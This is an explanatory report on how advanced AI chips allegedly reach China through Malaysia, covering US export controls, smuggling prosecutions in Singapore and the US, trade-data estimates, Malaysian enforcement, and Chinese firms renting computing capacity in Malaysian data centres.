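# US concerns over AI chip diversion to China through Malaysia

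## How US chip controls work and why Malaysia drew attention

The United States restricts sales of advanced artificial intelligence chips to China, and US officials suspect that Chinese companies have obtained them through Malaysia in two ways. In the first, someone buys servers containing the chips under a false declaration and ships them to China. In the second, the servers stay in Malaysian data centres and Chinese companies rent them remotely. The evidence for either consists of criminal charges, press reports, trade statistics and official findings of risk, which vary in strength.

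### The chips and the controls

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. The best known are the A100, the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell models, all graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. A manufacturer mounts the chips, often eight at a time, in a server, a heavy box that also holds ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Buyers seldom handle individual chips, so the term "smuggled chips" usually refers to smuggled servers. Data centres link hundreds or thousands of these servers into a cluster.

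The broad controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released its first rule on advanced computing chips (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS cited national security as the reason. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) describes the aim as constraining both the military and the commercial systems of potential adversaries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) contains the agency's fullest recent list of concerns: large amounts of computing power could help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction, run cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

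The list of barred chips then grew. According to the timeline in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it could no longer export the A100 and H100 to mainland China. By October 2023 the ban also covered the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had weakened to meet the first limits, and in April 2025 it expanded to the H20, another China-only model.

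As of December 2026, China may lawfully buy, with a licence, the H200 and less advanced chips that were already on sale in the United States. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that an applicant should expect a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of nearly 36,000, well above the limit.

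To meet the conditions, the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay US customers' orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States. A US laboratory must test samples of the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users.

In practice, the legal channel has nearly closed again, at least for Nvidia. BIS approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It is unclear how many arrived. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026),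 a Reuters story, adds that Beijing has restricted H200 imports and that around 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Chinese companies have never had a realistic lawful way to import Blackwell chips.

### One server, from factory to end user

Nvidia designs the H100 chip in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A server company might build eight H100s into a server bound for Malaysia and sell it to a reseller, perhaps in Singapore. The server company asks who the end user will be, and the reseller signs a declaration naming one, such as a data-centre operator in the Malaysian state of Johor. A freight forwarder books the shipment.

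US export controls can apply to a server that has never been in the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover US-made goods wherever they are. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. For advanced computing chips, that rule applies to destinations worldwide, as noted in the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

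If the Johor operator now sends the server to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, which means a shipment of an item subject to US export law from one foreign country to another. It needs a US licence even if nobody involved is American, and BIS would presumably refuse one. The January 2026 relaxation covers only exports from the United States, so an application to ship an H200 from Malaysia to China still faces a presumption of denial, even if the Chinese company could lawfully buy the same chip directly from the United States.

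A licence is also needed to hand the server to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if that company's office is across the road in Johor. The regulations call this an in-country transfer.

Diversion means moving the server to a destination, user or use that the export authorisation or the buyer's declaration did not cover. Shipping the Johor machine to Shenzhen under the original paperwork is diversion. Passing it to an undeclared Chinese subsidiary in Johor is also diversion, even though the machine crosses no border. Re-exporting it under a valid licence is not diversion.

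Almost everything in this chain depends on paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for tracking chips, points out that the controls govern sales and do not verify where chips end up. In the US cases it cites, investigators worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Until a new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the United States enforced no licence requirement on an ordinary sale to a Malaysian company, so the controls relied mostly on the buyer's declaration.

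### Hardware that leaves and hardware that stays

Investigators can physically search for hardware that leaves Malaysia for China. Someone has to pack it, book freight and describe it to customs in both countries. An inspector who visits the declared data centre will find the rack empty or holding a different machine. The legal questions are usually who lied about the destination and who knew.

Remote access leaves none of these traces, because the servers stay at their declared location. A customer in Beijing or Hangzhou logs in, uploads data, trains a model and downloads the result. An inspector counting machines would find all of them, but would need rental contracts, ownership records and probably the operator's usage logs to learn who is using them.

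Sending an H100 to China without a licence has been unlawful since 2022, but the legal status of renting one out in Malaysia is less clear. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its November 2026 rule as bringing protections on remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment, which implies that the two had differed. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.) Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". Some commentary calls both routes "smuggling", although lawyers still dispute whether the rentals were unlawful.

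Renting chips in Malaysia may serve a Chinese AI developer about as well as having them in China, since a model trained in Johor works just as well in Hangzhou. But a US rule or a nervous data center operator can cut off access to a rented cluster, and neither has much power over servers already in China.

### Why Malaysia

Malaysia has built data centres quickly. Approved investment in them rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4% of all approved investment in the country, to RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, in the first half of 2026 alone (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. These figures measure approvals rather than spending, and much of the investment is for land, buildings and power. Still, a country with this many new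 data centres has an obvious reason to order AI servers in bulk, which makes a false order easier to hide.

Much of the demand for Malaysian data centres comes openly from China. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some customer information and to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services. It therefore knew that these data centres had Chinese customers and accepted this up to a limit.

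Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres need not disclose who their end users are. It began requiring a permit for US AI chips leaving the country only in July 2025. Without import licences, the government has no ready list of which chips came in and for whom, so it has nothing to check outgoing shipments against. In November 2026 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) was still working with customs to find out whether any imported chips had left the country.

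Shipments of servers and chips from Taiwan to Malaysia jumped as the data centres went up, and people who suspect diversion often point to this increase. It is weak evidence by itself, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and legitimate data centre construction would also increase imports from there. Malaysia could also use many of these chips itself. If one H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity could run more than 900,000 of them. The real capacity for AI is lower because data centres also do other work, but even large imports could stay in Malaysia. An argument for diversion therefore needs evidence about the chips that left the country.

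Isabel Juniewicz compared Malaysian and Chinese trade records in a September 2026 piece listed in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This interpretation makes sense because a smuggler has reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs, but much less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, since China did not ban the trade. At an assumed $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, a gap of $3.2 billion would come to about 85,000 chips.

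Mismatched trade records are common, however, and often have innocent explanations. One country may record goods by origin and the other by their next stop, so a server shipped through Singapore or Hong Kong can appear in one country's records but not the other's. The gap is better evidence than the import surge, but it does not identify any particular server or seller.

### The request of March 2025

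US concern became public in early 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it said matched leading US models at a fraction of the cost. US officials began asking whether DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Soon afterwards Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia.

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips. According to Fortune's account of the interview, Washington wanted to be sure that servers reached their intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul said he had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten regulation of the data-centre sector. "Enforcement might sound easy, but it's not," he said, in a remark that The Diplomat's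 *Malaysia to Tighten Chip Controls After Pressure From US, Report Says* also quoted. The request shows that US officials were worried about the first route, the diversion of hardware in transit, but not that they had traced a particular shipment from Malaysia to China.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and pointed out that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. Systems that heavy can't be smuggled in luggage, but a freight forwarder can still ship them with false papers. US prosecutors alleged that method in August 2025, when they charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia.

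Customers billed through Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, which looked suspicious for so small a country. Nvidia replied that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing and that the products almost always went elsewhere. Both Nvidia and the Singapore government put actual shipments there at 1–2% of revenue. This explains the billing figure, but not where the products went.

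### How many chips reach China

The best published estimate of smuggling by all routes, from Epoch AI, is 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations divided by an H100's, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than two. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

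Epoch AI started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and investigative reporting describe as diverted or missing. It then added an allowance for undetected smuggling, which accounts for most of the estimate's range. The low end is therefore almost the same as the total already alleged, and would have to be lowered if some of the larger cases failed in court. At the high end, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

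An earlier estimate, from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), covered only 2024 and ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. It also used a probabilistic model based on public reporting. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces as well and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per single-card listing, which implied that some 100,000 H100s were for sale. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers of contraband have good reason to exaggerate.

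The two medians cover different periods and use different units, so the rise from 140,000 to 660,000 does not measure growth in smuggling. Both estimates cover hardware that ended up in China through Malaysia or any other route, and exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent in Johor.

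## Servers shipped through Malaysia under false end-user declarations

Most of what is publicly known about the hardware route comes from criminal cases in Singapore and the United States. Singapore prosecutors have charged five people and six companies over servers that went to Malaysia, but they have not said where the servers ended up. US prosecutors allege that other shipments went through Malaysia to China, and a Texas man and his company have pleaded guilty. Malaysia has run its own investigation since 2025 and has seized at least two shipments of AI servers at its main airport.

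### The Singapore case

The case began with an anonymous tip-off. Singapore police carried out raids on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. They were Alan Wei, chief executive of the Singapore technology company Aperia Cloud Services; Aaron Woon, its chief operating officer; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. At a press conference on 3 March, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, mentioned only these three arrests. A Reuters reporter there put the total at nine people across 22 locations, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

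Shanmugam showed reporters a map of the route. Dell and Super Micro, two US server makers, had supplied companies in Singapore, and the servers had then gone to Malaysia. Chua (2025) reported in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* that prosecutors at a hearing on 6 March accused Wei and Woon of deceiving both suppliers in 2024. The two men allegedly promised Super Micro that only the approved final recipient would get the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user.

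Later that month, prosecutors valued the transactions at US$390 million. The court offered the men bail of up to S$1 million and adjourned their cases to 2 May, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (2025).

The next charges came more than a year later, in April 2026, when prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, the Aperia group's chief financial officer, with fraud. In July they charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). By then, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), the alleged fraud by Wei, Woon and Lim ran from November 2023 to February 2025 and included a third supplier, Asus of Taiwan.

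The July charges also cover money laundering. Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house in 2024, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). Police value the house at about S$55 million (US$43 million) and have blocked its sale. They also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Wei alone now faces 11 charges.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, and took both companies to court. The two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), and Shi faces 41 charges. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the alleged offence as consenting to money laundering by the two companies. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers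 were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to 10 years in prison.

At an assumed $300,000 each, 917 servers would cost about $275 million. That would be most of the US$390 million, though prosecutors have not said how the number of servers relates to that sum. If each server held eight chips, there would be about 7,300 chips in all.

### Why the charge is fraud

Breaking US export rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore. The government does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally, as the Ministry of Home Affairs repeated in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It does enforce multilateral controls, but these do not include the US chip rules.

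Lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are. Shanmugam cited section 424B of the penal code, which carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both. He described fraud as making a false statement to get someone to do something they otherwise would not have done. On that description, prosecutors have to show that the accused knowingly gave a supplier false information about the end user to secure the sale. They do not have to prove that the servers went to China, or even that they contained chips under US export controls. US law matters mainly because it is why a company like Dell asks about the end user at all, and why it would probably have refused an honest order from China.

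The sales to Superphi and NJ Global Financial may be enough for the prosecution, though proof that the servers went to China would help. If Aperia told its suppliers that it would be the end user and then sold 917 servers to other companies, the statement looks false wherever the servers are now. Aperia could still argue that the suppliers knew about the resales, or that it meant to keep the servers when it ordered them, though a change of plan would be hard to believe after 41 separate transactions.

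The July charges against Li rest on a different statement. Prosecutors say he told Super Micro in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. Leasing out servers is a normal business, so prosecutors will presumably have to show that the company never intended to lease them.

Lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies said in July that their clients would contest all the charges. They asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said the deals had required compliance with the rules of several countries. The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for 14 August 2026. News reports since then give no trial date and mention no pleas from Woon, Lim, Li or Shi.

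### Where the servers went

Nobody has publicly established the servers' final destination. In March 2025 Shanmugam said there was some basis for assuming that they had left Malaysia, but he declined to speculate. He would say only that they "may contain Nvidia chips", so even the hardware was uncertain at that point. In November 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described the onward route as something police had been investigating and announced no finding. (Its statement covers a wider investigation that includes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power.)

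Singapore has trouble settling the question alone because the suppliers' records are in the United States and any record of an onward shipment would be in Malaysia or beyond. It asked both governments for information in March 2025. According to the ministry, Super Micro gave only limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and has asked again several times since September 2025, but says it has received little information or help. The ministry did not explain why. US prosecutors may not have wanted to share evidence, as they were presumably preparing their own case against people connected with Super Micro, whom they charged in March 2026.

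The supposed link to DeepSeek comes from domestic media, which connected the case to a transfer of Nvidia chips from Singapore to DeepSeek, according to The Vibes' *Singapore probing if servers shipped to Malaysia contained barred chips* (2025). The connection was easy to draw because the three men appeared in court a month after DeepSeek's breakthrough, while US officials were asking whether the company had bought chips through Singapore. When a Bloomberg reporter asked Shanmugam whether any of the chips had gone to DeepSeek, he said he knew only that the servers had gone to Malaysia. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. None of the charges described in the press involves DeepSeek.

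### US cases that name Malaysia

US prosecutors can charge the unlicensed export itself, so they allege a destination for the chips. In an early example from August 2025, they charged two people accused of shipping chips through Singapore and Malaysia.

In November 2025 US authorities arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California. Prosecutors allege that, starting in September 2023, the four conspired to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the front was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled any real estate. Defendant Brian Raymond's Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied the chips, and more than $3.89 million arrived from China to pay for the scheme.

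The indictment describes four exports. Two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. That is a small quantity, because the A100 is an older chip and 400 of them have about the same peak 8-bit speed as 126 H100s. Investigators stopped the other two exports, which involved 50 separate H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. All four defendants face charges of conspiracy, export violations and smuggling, as well as money laundering or conspiracy to commit it. Each export count carries up to 20 years in prison. Public reports mention no plea or verdict so far.

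A Texas case has got further, with guilty pleas in October 2025 from Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global. It involved at least $160 million worth of chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. CyberScoop puts the number at more than 7,000 H100s and H200s, with supposed customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local news report, says Hsu routed the chips through Singapore and Malaysia under fake shipping documents. A Malaysian customer on paper would not be enough to show that chips passed through the country. The same report says prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The court let Hsu stay free on bond until his sentencing, and no sentence has appeared in public reports.

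The newest and most detailed allegation about Malaysia concerns Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company called EarthMade, whom federal agents arrested on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about the end users, and re-exported them to China. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) values the servers at more than $300 million. According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024.

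Prosecutors allege that in one order, Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, and arranged their shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. They also allege that a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If prosecutors can prove that this conversation took place, they will have a participant's account of the shipment from Malaysia to China. No such account has yet been made public in the Singapore case. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. Lui faces one count of smuggling and two of conspiracy, and has not yet stood trial.

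In the biggest US case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of US AI technology to China. Prosecutors say the servers went first to a "Southeast Asian" company but don't name the country, so the case may not involve Malaysia. One of the defendants, former contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

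The indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that the group set up dummy servers for auditors to find and used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to them. An inspector who only counts machines and reads labels could therefore pass a site whose real servers had already been removed.

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, adds together the Florida, Texas, Super Micro and EarthMade cases. The total isn't a good measure of smuggling because it appears to combine $3.89 million in wire transfers with hardware worth $160 million, $510 million and $300 million, some of which agents intercepted. It also doesn't show how much went through Malaysia.

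Faisal's article also reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced servers found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer and said it did not know how they got there. That would be fairly direct evidence of diversion, but the article comes from a small outlet and still calls Jensen Huang Nvidia's chief executive more than two weeks after he resigned.

### Malaysia's investigation

MITI announced on 3 March 2025 that it was looking into the servers in the Singapore case. Its team included police, customs and the communications regulator, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe*. In April 2025 police opened an investigation under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's main export-control law. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) that police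 are looking at whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part.

The central bank and the tax authority are also involved, which should help. A company set up to pass servers on may have few staff and no data centre, but it still has to move millions of dollars. Investigators could use bank and tax records to identify it long after the hardware has gone. The records would be less useful for tracing the hardware, especially if the buyer paid from a third country. To trace it, investigators would need shipping records and probably help from foreign governments, as Singapore did.

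Saifuddin called the investigation "very complex" in November 2026 and said police had kept MITI informed of their progress, but he announced no findings. After 19 months, little more is publicly known about what happened to the servers from Singapore than when Shanmugam discussed them.

### The export permit

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice to the authorities to export, transit or tranship high-performance AI chips of US origin. Transhipment means moving cargo between ships or aircraft on the way to its destination. The rule therefore covers servers that never leave the airport as well as those leaving a Malaysian data centre.

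Under the permit requirement, customs officers can seize AI servers that lack a permit without having to prove that the buyer was Chinese or that anyone lied to Dell. When an exporter applies for a permit, the 30 days allow time to check whether the named buyer exists and has a place to install the servers.

Smugglers won't apply for the permit, and without import licences, customs cannot easily notice when servers go missing. An exporter could also name a false buyer in its application, much as the Singapore defendants allegedly did with their suppliers. The permit does not cover transfers within Malaysia, even to a Chinese company's subsidiary.

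It is hard to tell how well the permit works. The alleged transactions in Singapore, the completed exports in the Florida case and the EarthMade shipments all took place before Malaysia introduced it in July 2025. These cases may show how people used Malaysia before the rule, but they can't show whether it has deterred anyone since.

### The airport seizures

On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of Malaysia's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The paperwork listed them as electric components, and the shipper had no permit. Customs valued the servers at about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story. Around $407,000 per server is a plausible price for a recent eight-chip Nvidia machine.

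The servers in the October shipment had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. Customs would not name either country, so the seizure does not establish an attempted diversion to China, although that is the natural suspicion. Officials believe the syndicate behind the shipment made five smuggling attempts, including one in June, when customs seized 72 servers at the same airport. A Malaysian company that handled the October shipment is helping with the investigation.

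In the Singapore case, by contrast, a buyer allegedly lied to the manufacturer at the start about who would use the servers. At the airport, someone lied to customs about what was in the boxes, and apparently didn't need a Malaysian data centre as cover because the cargo was only passing through. A US supplier's checks on its customer would not catch the false customs declaration. If the shipping papers were accurate, a customs inspection would not reveal a false promise to the supplier.

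Inspections can catch mislabelled servers only if officers open the right boxes. Customs has not said whether it acted on a tip-off in October or picked the shipment by chance, and the number of other shipments it is likely to be missing depends heavily on the answer. The June and October seizures totalled 102 servers, or about 800 chips if each held eight. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China by all routes is more than 300 times that.

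## Chinese firms renting Nvidia computing power in Malaysia

Chinese companies also rent time on Nvidia chips that stay in Malaysia. Unlike smuggling, much of this business is open, and the main dispute is whether it broke any US rule before November 2026. The best-known case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers. US investigators also suspect it of sending chips to China, which it denies.

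### How a rental works

A rental usually involves three businesses. A landlord, such as the data-centre operator DayOne or YTL, supplies the building, electricity and cooling. A tenant, often a "neocloud" (a cloud provider that mainly rents out AI chips), installs its own servers there. The tenant's customers pay to use the servers over a network. One firm can play two of these roles. YTL, for example, owns data centres and is also an Nvidia cloud partner.

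MITI described Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, as a data-centre tenant that brought its own servers and AI chips into Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). A caption in The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a YTL site in Johor. If Speedmatrix owned those chips, Alibaba was renting, but if Alibaba owned them, it would have needed a US licence to receive them, even in Johor.

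The training data a customer uploads can be enormous, but the finished model is a file of numbers that fits on one ordinary hard drive. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which would take about an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit connection.

### The engineers with hard drives

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to build AI models there and take them back to China.

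The Journal reported 80 terabytes of data, apparently per suitcase, or 320 terabytes across all four. At 15 drives to a suitcase, each drive would have held a little over five terabytes, an ordinary size. Some retellings multiplied 80 terabytes by all 60 drives and got 4.8 petabytes, but no hard disk on sale at the time held 80 terabytes. Sending 320 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take a month, so there was a practical reason to fly the drives.

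If each server held eight chips, the company had rented about 2,400 chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute about as fast as H100s. A cluster of 2,400 H100s could do that in about seven weeks. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the rent would be around $3.5 million a month, while buying the servers would cost about $90 million.

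MITI responded that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story, the ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It added that circumventing export controls was illegal. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese firms to obey local law and opposed coercing other countries to restrict cooperation with China.

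The export permit that Malaysia introduced a month later would not have affected the engineers, because they planned to take home an AI model rather than chips.

### Why renting was widely treated as lawful

US export controls apply mainly to the movement of goods, software and technology, and renting out a chip's computing power doesn't move the chip. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS said that providing computing capacity was a service its regulations did not cover.

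Members of Congress seem to have read the law the same way. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let BIS control remote access to restricted items, but the Senate did not take it up. The bill shows that a cloud company could reasonably have thought it was acting within the law, though it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, because Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt.

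BIS set out exceptions in guidance on 13 May 2025. It warned that a company might need a licence if it knew both that the chips would be used to train an AI model for a customer headquartered in China and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning applied to companies selling chips to cloud providers, to providers that already had them and to Americans who helped with the training. Under BIS's regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to ask how its chips would be used.

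This did not affect most commercial work. A neocloud that rented servers to a Chinese shopping company for a customer-service chatbot had little to fear. If the customer also sold to the Chinese military, the neocloud's position was much less clear, since the same language model might answer shoppers and sort intercepted messages. BIS had given providers a reason to investigate their Chinese customers but had not told providers to stop serving them.

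The legality of a rental also depended on who owned the chips, because a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence to receive them even in Malaysia. A Chinese company could rent servers from a Singaporean neocloud, but needed a licence to buy the same servers for its own Malaysian neocloud. If a neocloud was secretly Chinese-owned, the sale of chips to it could have been illegal even if they never left the data centre.

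BIS restricted such rentals directly only in its November 2026 rule.

### How much of Malaysia's capacity serves China

Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That share would be around 700 megawatts, enough to power at most about 470,000 H100s, not far below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled into China. If even a third of the Chinese share were used for AI, Malaysian rentals would be a significant source of computing power for Chinese companies.

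Few of the tenants are publicly known. Besides Alibaba, the largest company among them is ByteDance, which created TikTok. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. The chips would need roughly 70 megawatts, about a tenth of the capacity thought to serve China. The report described a plan, so it does not show how many of the chips were installed.

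Nvidia's 49% cap on its cloud partners' Chinese business limits this demand only loosely. The cap is Nvidia's own condition, not a US legal limit. It restricts the Chinese share of a partner's services but not the total amount, so a partner that doubles its other business can double its Chinese business too. A partner could stay under the cap and still rent one Chinese company enough chips to train a leading model.

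The estimate of half and the cap of 49% measure different things. The estimate is a share of Malaysia's total data-centre capacity, including buildings with no Nvidia chips, so it can't show whether a particular partner broke the cap. Nvidia would need the partner's customer records to determine that.

### Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it grew into the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story. US investigators have been examining possible smuggling and the company's ownership, which is relevant because of the rule on Chinese parent companies.

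In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia technology. At $300,000 a server, that would buy about 6,700 servers with 53,000 chips, which would need around 80 megawatts. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough for about 12,000 H100s. The difference isn't evidence of smuggling, because the other chips could be at YTL's site, in other countries or still in boxes. But investigators with invoices, leases and electricity bills could make the comparison more accurately, and a large shortfall would be hard for Megaspeed to explain.

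The US inquiry began in 2024, when the Commerce Department detected suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said investigators had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

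The two departments issued the statement partly to answer press reports that the inquiry had stalled. The New York Times and Bloomberg had reported that Commerce paused it after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025, according to *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. The statement presents the handover to the Justice Department as a normal next step, but it is a weak rebuttal because it gives no date for the handover and mentions no investigative step after June 2025.

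Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore continue, separately from the fraud prosecution of the Aperia executives. Prosecutors have not named Megaspeed in any of the charges reported in that case.

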